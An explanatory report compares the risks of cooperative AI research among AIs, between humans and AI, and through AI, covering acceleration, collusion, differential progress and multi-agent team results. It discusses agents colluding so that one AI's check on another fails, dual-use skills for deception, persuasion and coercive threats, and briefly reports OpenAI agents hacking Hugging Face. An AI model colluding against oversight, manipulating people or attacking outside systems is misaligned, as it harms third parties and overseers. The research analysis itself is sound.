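# Comparing the risks of three kinds of cooperative AI research: among AIs, between humans and AI, and among people through AI

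## The three kinds of cooperation and the costs compared

Cooperative AI is a field of research on how artificial intelligence can help people, machines and organisations solve problems of cooperation, in which they could all do better together than apart but may fail to. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gave the field its name and defined it as AI research that tries to help individuals, "humans and machines, to find ways to improve their joint welfare". Its examples range from cars merging in traffic to governments preparing for a pandemic.

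Cooperative AI research can have unintended effects. A technique that helps AI systems work together may also make them more capable in general, which would bring powerful AI closer for all developers, including careless ones. It may also help the systems reach agreements that harm others. Funders and researchers therefore have reason to ask whether some kinds of this research are less risky than others.

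### Who cooperates with whom

Dafoe and colleagues observed that separate research communities had formed around cooperation among people, among artificial agents, and between the two. The three kinds of cooperation follow from this division.

AI–AI cooperation means two or more AI agents acting so that they or their principals do better together than apart. An agent is a system that pursues a goal with some independence, and its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A small real-world example is *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long marketplace that the AI company Anthropic ran among 69 of its employees. Anthropic's model Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell and buy. Claude agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals without asking the employees for approval. In the run whose results were honoured, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000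 in total, and the employees later met to hand over the goods.

In human–AI teaming, a person and an AI system work together on a task. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind workbench for this kind of work. A mathematician brings an open problem and settles the goals in conversation with a coordinating agent. Other agents then search the literature, write code and attempt proofs, and the mathematician can redirect them at any time.

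In AI-mediated cooperation, people use an AI tool to cooperate with each other. For example, two traders without a common language can bargain through machine translation, one of the tools that Dafoe and colleagues list, while still making the offers and the final decision themselves. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) mentions more ambitious uses, such as searching a wide range of possible settlements to a dispute, monitoring an agreement, or acting as a mediator.

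Real systems often fit more than one of these descriptions. The co-mathematician is a tool for supporting mathematicians, but it is also a hierarchy of AI agents, in which a project coordinator hands work to other coordinators, which pass parts of it to specialists. It scored 48% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark of very hard mathematical problems, a record at the time, so it also advanced machine problem-solving. Zheng and colleagues did this without training a new model; their system organises calls to commercially available ones.

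Project Deal belongs under AI–AI cooperation because the agents made the decisions, though one could also describe it as people trading with the help of AI. If the agents had only drafted offers for the employees to approve, it would have been AI-mediated cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues expected people to hand bargaining over to their agents as the agents improve, as when self-driving cars coordinate directly with each other.

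They also treat human–AI teaming as peripheral to their field. A person and an assistant form a "vertical" pair, in which the person's wishes take priority, and if the assistant fully shares those wishes, the two have nothing to bargain over. They see cooperative AI as mainly about "horizontal" cases, which involve several principals whose wishes all count. Trust and credible promises matter much more in these cases.

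### Shared goals and competing goals

How hard it is to cooperate depends on how closely the parties' interests align. In a common-interest setting, all agents want the same outcome and need only coordinate. Suppose Ann and Bob arranged to meet but forgot to say where. In each cell below, the first number is Ann's payoff and the second is Bob's.

| | Bob goes to the station | Bob goes to the museum |
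|---|---|---|
| **Ann goes to the station** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann goes to the museum** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither of them gains by misleading the other, so talking nearly eliminates the problem, because one can name a place and the other will go there. Without talk they have to rely on habit, and their habits can conflict. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American rules for letting an emergency vehicle pass and another on Indian rules, which have drivers pull over to the opposite side. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

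In a mixed-motive setting, the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or "defect", meaning put private gain first. The payoffs here are the ones Dafoe and colleagues use.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Ann defects** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Whatever Bob does, Ann gets half a point more by defecting. She gets 1.5 instead of 1 if he cooperates, and 0 instead of −0.5 if he defects. The same is true for Bob, so both defect and get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had cooperated. Promising to cooperate does not help, because each still gains half a point by breaking the promise.

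Repetition can help. Suppose the game goes on indefinitely, and Bob cooperates until Ann defects, then never again. Defecting brings her 1.5 once and nothing later, while steady cooperation brings her 1 in every round. If she values each round at a fraction δ of the round before it, steady cooperation is worth 1/(1 − δ) in total. This is at least 1.5 whenever δ is one third or more, so she does not need to be very patient for cooperation to be worth as much as defecting.

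Project Deal was a mixed-motive setting because buyer and seller both stood to gain from a trade, but the price determined how they split the gain. In parallel runs of the market, Anthropic gave some employees a weaker Claude model without telling them. The same broken bicycle, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $65 when the stronger model sold it and $38 when the weaker one did. Employees still rated the two models' deals about equally fair. This was a pilot among volunteers from a single company, but it shows how agents can keep reaching agreements while one principal consistently does worse than another.

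According to Hammond and colleagues, almost every real interaction of interest is mixed-motive. They expect agents with the same goal to coordinate better as AI systems become generally more capable, but warn that greater capability may make outcomes worse when agents' goals differ.

### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

Dafoe and colleagues sort the capabilities that cooperation needs into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Understanding means taking adequate account of the consequences of one's actions and how others will behave, which often requires working out what they believe and want. For example, a researcher who would gladly join a colleague on the colleague's favourite problem may pick a different one because she does not know which it is. Communication could fix that if the two share enough background to interpret each other. It works less well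 when interests conflict, because the speaker may then gain by lying and the listener has reason to ignore the message.

Commitment is the ability to bind oneself credibly to a course of action. If Ann can bind herself to cooperate exactly when Bob does, he gets 1 point in the prisoner's dilemma for cooperating and 0 for defecting, so he cooperates. A contract can bind her in this way, and so can a reputation that she would hate to lose. Institutions are the rules around the players, from the convention of driving on one side of the road to courts and constitutions. In the table above, a fine of more than half a point for each defection would make cooperation the better choice whatever the other player did. Much of an institution lies outside any single agent, so an "institution" in this list may be a social arrangement that no AI system has to learn.

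All of these concern cooperative capability, which is what a system can do that bears on cooperation. Cooperative propensity is what the system tends to do when it could cooperate or not. The Cooperative AI Foundation treats the two as separate subjects of study. For example, Cecilia Elena Tilli points out in the foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* that being able to deceive is distinct from being inclined to. Spite, vengefulness and attachment to a particular idea of fairness are also propensities.

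An agent with a cooperative propensity need not always cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always cooperates gets a payoff of −0.5 when its partner defects, while the partner gets 1.5, and few people would let such an agent act for them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* therefore calls for tendencies that bring mutual benefit even when exploitative agents are present.

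Such tendencies are hard to observe in current systems. Tilli argues that prisoner's dilemma experiments with current language models prove little, since the game is probably in their training data and their behaviour changes with the wording. The models also pursue goals rather loosely. A model may "cooperate" because it failed to find a way to gain by defecting, which a more competent successor would find.

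The distinction complicates the comparison of risks. Making a model less vengeful would probably not make it better at writing code, so work on propensities seems unlikely to speed up AI progress much. But a readiness to get along with other agents might be undesirable in agents that are supposed to compete.

### Acceleration and collusion

Acceleration means general AI progress arriving earlier than it otherwise would have. Research causes it through a capability externality, an increase in AI systems' general abilities that is a side effect of pursuing the research's stated aim. Whether acceleration is a cost depends on how much one values the lost time. The Cooperative AI Foundation argues that any gap between AI systems' goals and people's becomes more dangerous as the systems become more generally intelligent, which would make time to close the gap valuable. Someone who expects faster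 progress to do mainly good would not count acceleration as a cost, and might count it as a benefit.

Collusion is cooperation among agents that harms people outside the group or defeats rules meant to keep the agents apart. Hammond and colleagues use the term for "unwanted cooperation between AI systems", and Dafoe and colleagues had already listed it among the possible downsides of their own field. The prisoner's dilemma shows how close collusion is to the cooperation the field is trying to achieve. Suppose Ann and Bob run rival petrol stations, and "cooperate" means keeping the price high. Repetition and binding promises still raise their payoffs from 0 to 1 each, but drivers pay more, and the table doesn't include their losses. Similarly, when one AI system checks another's work, the check is worth little if the two collude.

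A project can speed up AI progress without making collusion easier, and vice versa. Suppose a team finds a cheap way to train an assistant to carry out a person's long and complicated plans. Developers everywhere might adopt the method, which would speed up AI progress but give no agent a new way to conspire with a rival firm's agent. Now suppose a team designs a way for two trading agents to prove to each other that they will keep a secret bargain. This would be very useful to colluders but would do almost nothing to improve a model's mathematics or programming. Ranking the three kinds of cooperation by acceleration may therefore give a different order from ranking them by collusion. The two risks also can't be added together, because they have no common unit. Acceleration is measured in months of lost time, and collusion in overcharged customers or failed safety checks.

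Risk alone is also a poor guide to what is worth doing. A project whose results nobody uses carries the least risk, so a funder who looked only at side effects would favor such projects. A somewhat risky project that prevents damaging conflicts between AI agents could easily be the better choice. The Cooperative AI Foundation therefore asks whether a research area is important, whether progress is feasible, and whether others would do the work anyway.

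A project's counterfactual effect is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. If others would do the same work anyway, both the project's benefits and its harms should be discounted. For example, if a large company was about to publish a training method next month, an academic team that publishes it today brings it forward by a month at most. If nobody else would have studied how agents come to keep their promises, the team that does so can take credit for the full benefit, but is also responsible for any harm colluders do with the results.

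### Differential progress

Because many projects have both good and bad effects, the Cooperative AI Foundation aims for differential progress, which means advancing beneficial abilities relative to dangerous or dual-use ones. A dual-use ability serves cooperation but also deception, threats or exclusion. The Foundation favours research on capabilities that raise social welfare in a wide range of environments over research on capabilities that also help an agent deceive, manipulate or disempower others.

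Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk, who also worked for the Cooperative AI Foundation, and Sammy Martin, a doctoral student at King's College London, argued for this policy at a seminar in March 2022. In their abstract for the Foundation's *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI* (2022), they claim that skills which help an agent perform well among other agents can reduce social welfare, even when those skills are central to cooperation. For example, an agent that understands others can manipulate them more easily, and one that can commit to a peace agreement can also commit to a threat. They conclude that the Foundation should concentrate on skills that robustly raise social welfare and avoid those that are dangerously dual-use.

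The game of Chicken supports their point about commitment. Two drivers head straight for each other. In the payoffs Dafoe and colleagues use, each driver gets 1 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. A driver who can commit to going straight leaves her opponent a choice between 0.5 and 0, so he swerves. This avoids a crash, but compared with both swerving, she gains half a point and he loses half a point. The ability to commit, which helped both players in the prisoner's dilemma, here lets one player force the outcome she prefers, and a researcher who improves that ability cannot easily enable the first use without the second.

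The abstract gives understanding and commitment as examples of dual-use skills but names no robustly beneficial skill. The recommendation therefore depends on being able to tell the two kinds apart. Clifton and Martin acknowledge this, writing that knowing whether progress is differential requires a rigorous definition and a way to measure it, and they describe their own contribution to both as "early-stage work". The word "relative" also raises a difficulty, because a project that greatly improves a beneficial skill and slightly improves a dangerous one may do well on a relative test and still leave the world with more of the dangerous skill.

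Researchers have since developed new measurements, but these haven't settled the matter. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) defines cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals that bring mutual gains, across many environments and many kinds of partner. It reports a contest in which 25 teams built agents for simulated situations such as haggling, strikes and alliances, all using the same language model with 9 billion parameters. The average score was 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best agents differed from a simple "rational" baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion. That skill is highly dual-use, so a developer who trained agents to do well on this test might end up with better manipulators. The result comes from one small model and 14 held-out scenarios,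 and a stronger model might succeed by other means.

A total score hides this sort of thing, so some later work tries to measure the separate capabilities behind it. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used a statistical method to infer capability profiles from the results of an earlier contest, Melting Pot. The Cooperative AI Foundation has funded a 2025–2026 project at Uppsala University to measure the capabilities behind coercion, some of which also make cooperative commitments credible. The Foundation has also scheduled a seminar for 5 November 2026 on how well AI agents can persuade, deceive and coerce each other.

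## How cooperation research can speed up AI progress

Suppose a university team studies how AI agents can divide up a large job without repeating each other's work. The team publishes a training environment, a simulated setting in which agents practise a task and receive rewards, and models that practise there become much better at running long projects. An AI company then uses the environment to train its next model. That model does more useful work, so customers pay more for it and investors put up more money, which buys computing power for the model after that. The company's researchers also use the model to speed up their experiments. Although the team only wanted agents to cooperate, powerful AI arrives a little earlier because of both the extra money and the faster experiments.

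The best-documented link in this chain is that work on a safety goal can also make AI systems more capable. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) introduced the term "capabilities externalities" for this side effect. One of its examples is teaching AI systems what users prefer, which some researchers regard as a safety goal. But users prefer smarter models, so training a language model on their preferences across tasks like summarising and programming can amount to making it more intelligent in general. The example is close to human–AI teaming, because an assistant that knows what its user wants is also a better teammate.

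There is less evidence that developers adopt methods from cooperation research in particular. Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician shows that organising existing models into a team can produce a record score, but the company may not have needed outside research to do this. AI companies have published figures on how much their own systems speed up research, but outsiders cannot easily check these figures. It is conjecture that published methods lead to more revenue and investment. A more useful product usually earns more, but a company changes many things between models, so it would be hard to say how much of its income came from any one method.

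### A rough estimate

A simple formula gives a sense of the size of the effect:

time gained = speed-up of frontier research × share of developers adopting × months by which the work arrives early

Frontier research here means research at the companies that build the most capable models. The speed-up is how much faster a company's research goes once it uses the method. The share should give more weight to developers who contribute more to progress. The last factor, the counterfactual one, is the project's head start over whoever would have published the method next. The numbers below are illustrative.

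| Project | Speed-up | Share adopting | Months early | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected method | 1% | 20% | 3 | 0.006 months (about 0.18 days) |
| Commercially obvious method | 2% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.005 months (about 0.15 days) |
| Rare breakthrough | 10% | 80% | 12 | 0.96 months (about 29 days) |

The obvious method speeds up AI progress by 1% (2% × 50%) while it is in use, five times as much as the neglected method's 0.2% (1% × 20%). But it advances progress by slightly less time overall, because a competitor would have published it two weeks later.

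Neglected work therefore tends to have larger counterfactual benefits and harms. If the neglected method also prevents conflicts between agents, the world gets three extra months of that benefit, compared with half a month for the obvious method. The number of months multiplies both the good and the harm, so it doesn't change their ratio. Funders usually count neglect in a project's favour, but it increases the size of a project's net effect whether that effect is good or bad, so they can't use it to tell good projects from bad ones.

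The formula's estimate could be too high, partly because researchers who lack one method will use another. The speed-up should therefore be measured against the next-best option. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how easily one laboratory switched. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the workloads OpenAI analysed, but other models made up about 85% of the drop. The estimate could also be too low, because the formula leaves out compounding. If faster research produces better research tools, or if higher revenue pays for more computing power, the gain could keep growing after the head start is over.

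### Measuring the side effect

Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed that researchers who claim to have made models safer measure how much their method advances its safety goal and how much it improves general performance, such as accuracy at recognising images. The case for a method is clearest when it improves safety and leaves general performance about the same. Hendrycks and Mazeika don't consider added capability bad in itself, since a more intelligent model may avoid more accidents but may also do more damage if someone misuses it.

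Some researchers object that they need more capable systems to study long-term problems. The argument is tempting in cooperative AI because current agents pursue goals too loosely to reveal much about their propensities. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many others already work on capabilities, so safety researchers can wait and use the results.

They also wrote a questionnaire for researchers to fill in about their safety papers. Its questions include whether the work helps with general goals such as planning, reasoning or carrying out clear instructions, and whether general cognitive ability strongly predicts the skill being studied. A project that teaches an assistant to infer its user's wishes would get several yeses, while a project on why agents become vengeful would get few or none. Their list of worthwhile research problems includes cooperative AI, "subject to capabilities externalities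 constraints". They rated it high on importance and neglect but low on tractability, and described the ratings as rough estimates. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) similarly argues that papers on AI alignment should briefly assess whether their techniques would help malicious or irresponsible users.

Answers to a questionnaire depend on the author's judgement. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safetywashing* that such judgements are unreliable and that researchers should rely on measurements instead. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress. To find out where this could happen, they checked how closely scores on standard safety tests follow general ability.

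They took 26 chat models and 12 tests of general ability, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning, and rescaled each test to have the same mean and spread. They then combined each model's scores into a weighted sum, choosing the weights that made the sums differ most between models. These weights are called the first principal component, or PC₁. If B is the matrix of rescaled scores, with one row per model, then model *i*'s capability score is entry *i* of B·PC₁. This score accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. They then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety test, and compared the rankings using a Spearman correlation, which is 100% if the two rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. In the table, a higher score on a safety test always means a safer model.

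| Safety test | What a model has to do | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understand long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognise everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Give answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treat groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
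| GCG | Resist automatically generated attacks on its safeguards | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoid harm and power-seeking in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Avoid repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The ability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, so a safety test that has an 80% correlation with general capability is hardly a separate measurement. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests are closely tied to general capability.

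More capable models do better on ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises moral considerations, but worse on MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test, which measure how models behave. This difference resembles the one between cooperative capability and cooperative propensity, and gives some support to the idea that work on propensities is less likely to speed up AI. But Ren and colleagues warn against relying on the distinction without measuring each case, because they found that plausible arguments were a poor guide to how benchmark scores correlate with capabilities.

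The correlations are also only indirect evidence of a capability externality. They show that more capable models score higher on a test, not that a method for raising the score will make a model more capable. To detect the externality, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the method and compare the general abilities of the two versions, which is closer to what Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended.

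*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that would pay only for projects whose correlation with general capability, calculated using Ren and colleagues' method, stays below a threshold. This rule is hard to apply to projects that produce a training method or a theory, because the correlation can be calculated only for a test, so someone must first decide which test should represent the project.

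### Cooperation tests and general ability

To apply Ren and colleagues' method to cooperation, researchers would need results from a few dozen models on the same cooperation test. Smith and colleagues' contest can't provide them, because every team used the same language model. Researchers would also have to test every model with the same partners, since a model's result in a negotiation depends on who it negotiates with. Finally, they would need to score common-interest and mixed-motive settings separately, and do the same for unwillingness and inability to cooperate, because a combined score could hide a strong correlation in just one of them.

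Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, made a start. They placed ten copies of a model in a simulation in which each copy had tasks that required information held by the others. Sending information cost nothing, and the instructions told every copy to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many tasks as perfect play would have, the weaker o3-mini 50%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 79%. Across eight models, the correlation between performance and general capability was only 0.16. (They measured capability by a public ranking in which users vote for the better of two answers.)

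They also tested willingness and skill separately. When software automatically answered every request for information, o3 reached 95% of perfect play, so it could do the work. When software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, o3 reached 15%. This suggests that o3's weak result came mainly from failing to share information, which greater general ability would not necessarily fix.

However, eight models are too few to settle the matter. The usual 95% interval around a correlation of 0.16 would run from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the true relationship could be strong in either direction. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) show how misleading small samples can be. They ran four safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models. Among the first seven models, two of the tests seemed to trade off against each other, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models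 the correlation was 0.02.

The scoring method also mattered. One of the tests asks models to judge whether records of agents' actions are safe. A score that averaged success on the safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with a test of general knowledge, while a score that counted only the safe records correlated at 0.16. A cooperation researcher could make the same project look risky or harmless by choosing a different score.

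Other studies also suggest that cooperation is partly separate from general ability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how prone models are to unsafe behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between capability and safe behaviour. According to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), models from different companies have become similar in competitive games but still differ in how much they cooperate. However, the newest models in that study played each situation only once. If these findings hold up, developers can't count on larger models to become cooperative by themselves, and research on cooperation could help make them so. The findings don't show whether such research would also make models more capable.

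### AI systems that do AI research

The potential speed-up from cooperation methods may be growing, because AI systems now do much of the work of AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own research and development Claude performs. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and was fully autonomous in none of it. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

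In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research organisation now gets 3.1 workdays from agents for each workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

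Both companies rely on cooperation for this. People direct the agents, and some of OpenAI's agents start other agents to help them. If teams of agents outperform single ones, a method that let one person direct more agents, or that stopped agents from repeating each other's work, could directly speed up AI research. A method for bargaining between rival firms' agents would be less useful for this, because agents inside one laboratory all work for the same principal.

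All these figures come from the companies themselves. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built its index from internal records, including Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. OpenAI calls its own measurements preliminary. A company may want to look advanced to investors and cautious to regulators, so outsiders can't easily tell which way the figures might be biased.

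There is also evidence against a large and lasting acceleration. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe it had doubled the speed. At OpenAI, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents produced was high-level planning. OpenAI's researchers each ran a record number of experiments in August, but the company's computing power had also grown a great deal, so the agents may account for only part of the increase.

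Work that people still have to do limits the overall gain. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, an instance of Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work becomes *k* times faster, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*) times faster. Suppose writing and reviewing code each take half the time, and agents make the writing ten times faster. The whole job then becomes 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, times faster. Even if the writing took no time, the job would only become twice as fast.

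Amdahl's law also implies that speeding up the remaining human work becomes more important. In the same example, a method that makes review 20% faster would have sped up the whole process by 9% before agents took over the writing, compared with 18% afterward. Methods that help people direct and check agents could therefore contribute more to acceleration as agents do more of the other work.

Misbehaving agents can slow research down too. After its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Research that made agents more trustworthy could prevent such pauses, and so might bring powerful AI closer even if it didn't make models more capable.

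Acceleration would be less worrying if safety research sped up as much. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) raises the possibility that automation will speed up both, but notes that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work, or about 12% counting only AI-driven research. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative, and some safety research needs people more than computers. Some people inside the companies regard the speed as a danger. OpenAI's chief scientist called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

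### Whether the field is too small to matter

One might object that cooperation research is too small to make a difference compared with what AI companies spend. The median OpenAI researcher now uses more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000, which is more than most universities pay a postdoctoral researcher a year.

The formula for time gained does not include a project's cost. Others can copy a published method almost for free, so its effect depends on how much research its adopters do. A university team's 1% improvement could spread through a very large laboratory.

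Laboratory spending matters mainly because it reduces how much sooner academic research can produce a discovery. A company that spends heavily on agents will soon discover whatever makes them obviously more useful, so an academic team can bring that discovery forward by only a few weeks. The reply based on laboratory spending is therefore convincing for commercially obvious work. It is weaker for work that companies neglect, although they may also have little use for the results.

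The reply also depends on the average project being typical. If the effects add up, a hundred projects like the neglected one in the first table would bring AI forward by 18 days in total, compared with 29 days for the single breakthrough in the last row. A few widely useful projects could speed up AI more than all the others together, and a small field could still produce one of them.

Anyone who dismisses the risk because the field is small also has to explain how such a small field could do much good. It might do so by influencing early decisions about AI systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite a report for the US Department of Defense, which estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. If cooperation research mainly informs these decisions, for example by showing developers which agents are unsafe to put together, it could do a lot of good without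 speeding up frontier research much.

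## Cooperation among AI agents: shared goals and competing goals

Research on cooperation among AI agents covers two situations. In one, a single principal, such as a company developing a program, runs a team of agents with a shared goal. In the other, the agents serve different principals, such as a buyer and a seller, whose interests partly conflict. According to *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a call for proposals from the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, most current cases are teams run by a single principal, but agents from different principals are beginning to interact on shared digital infrastructure.

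### How a team of agents works

A common way to organise a team of agents is the orchestrator-and-workers design, in which a lead agent divides up a task and hands the parts to other agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a commercial product that answers research questions this way. The lead agent makes a plan and saves it to a separate memory, because the model loses text once its working context exceeds 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). It then starts three to five workers and gives each an objective, a format for its answer and limits on what to cover. The workers search the web at the same time, each in its own context, and send back condensed findings. The lead agent combines these and either starts more workers or finishes. A final agent then matches the claims in the report to their sources.

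Dividing a question among a team of AI agents works best when the question has many independent parts. When Anthropic asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, a team of agents split up the list and found the answers, while a single agent searched for them one after another and failed. On Anthropic's internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as its lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as its workers outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%.

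However, the team also used much more computing power. In Anthropic's data, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token count alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The 90.2% gain therefore combines the benefits of dividing up the work and doing more of it.

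Some of the engineering was about cooperation. Early versions started 50 workers for simple questions, and in one case two workers repeated the same search about supply chains. Anthropic dealt with these problems mainly by rewriting the agents' instructions, and it has published example prompts that other developers can copy.

### Teams compared with single agents

To find out what cooperation itself contributes, researchers have to give the single agent as much computing power as the team. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, splits a team's apparent gain into two parts:

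team − single run = (team − best method without communication) + (best method without communication − single run)

Here the best method without communication has the same budget as the team. It could be one agent that thinks for longer, or a vote among several separate answers. Only the first bracket measures the effect of cooperation.

An experiment by Choi and colleagues, which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed, shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Five copies of a model answered questions separately and then debated them. The debate was right 71.5% of the time, 4.5 points more than a single run (67.0%). But a majority vote among the five separate answers was right 74.7% of the time, so the debate made the result about 3 points worse. The vote also took less computation, because it needed only the answers produced before the debate. Across nine studies, teams scored 4.2 points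 lower on average than single-agent methods that used repeated sampling or a matched budget.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect this. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent has in its context, and M the messages that members of a team pass to each other. If the team computes M from C, then

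I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. This is the data processing inequality. In plain terms, a summary can lose a clue but can't add one.

Tran and Kiela tested the idea on questions that require combining several facts, giving single agents and teams the same number of tokens for reasoning. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and the best team design, a debate, averaged 38.0%. With 100 tokens, the debate averaged 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%, but they note that 100 tokens is too few for either approach to reason usefully.

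The inequality compares a team with a single agent that makes perfect use of its context. Real models often miss things in long contexts, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up when this happens. The argument also depends on the team having no additional information, but workers that search the web or run programs can discover new facts. It therefore applies better to self-contained questions than to research or engineering.

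*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks in which agents use tools. It compares single agents with four team designs: agents with an orchestrator, agents that debate as equals, a mixture of the two, and independent agents whose answers are simply put together. The percentage changes in the table are relative to the single agent's score.

| Task | Single agent's score | Best team's score | Change with best team | Change with worst team |
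|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The change averaged −0.3% across all tasks and team designs. Financial analysis can be divided among agents, since one can read company filings while another follows the news. But making a wall in Minecraft takes three quick steps that have to happen in order. One team had an agent check an inventory that every agent could already see.

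Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same maximum number of steps, but the teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens, so the table may overstate how well teams perform compared with single agents. Using a team tended to lower performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If that pattern holds, teams will be worthwhile on fewer tasks as models improve. The pattern is only a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explained 37% of the variation in results not used to fit it, and the two software tests used just 20 tasks each.

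### Coding teams with newer models

More recent experiments give agents much longer jobs. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) tested Codex, OpenAI's coding product, on building whole programs from scratch. In the paper's main benchmark, ProgramBench, the agent gets a program's documentation and a working copy whose code it cannot see, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. Hidden tests check the result. On 30 randomly chosen tasks, teams passed slightly more of these tests than single agents but cost about three times as much.

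| Model | Single agent | Team | Cost of team relative to single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 times |
| GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | 3.1 times |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | 2.6 times |

At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better. The team's 4.7-point gain with GPT-6.1 Sol is also less impressive than it looks, because 2.5 of those points came from a single task. With GPT-5.6 Sol, two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, more than the average gap between teams and single agents.

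Teams did better on hard tasks, where they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score by 8.8 points. Lyu and colleagues found that single agents tended to stop as soon as their own checks passed, even when many hidden tests still failed. They then told the single agent to probe the original program thoroughly before writing any code. This raised its score by 6.7 points and its cost by 50%, whereas using a team raised the cost by 275%. Most of the team's average gain therefore seems to have come from extra checking, which a single agent could also do.

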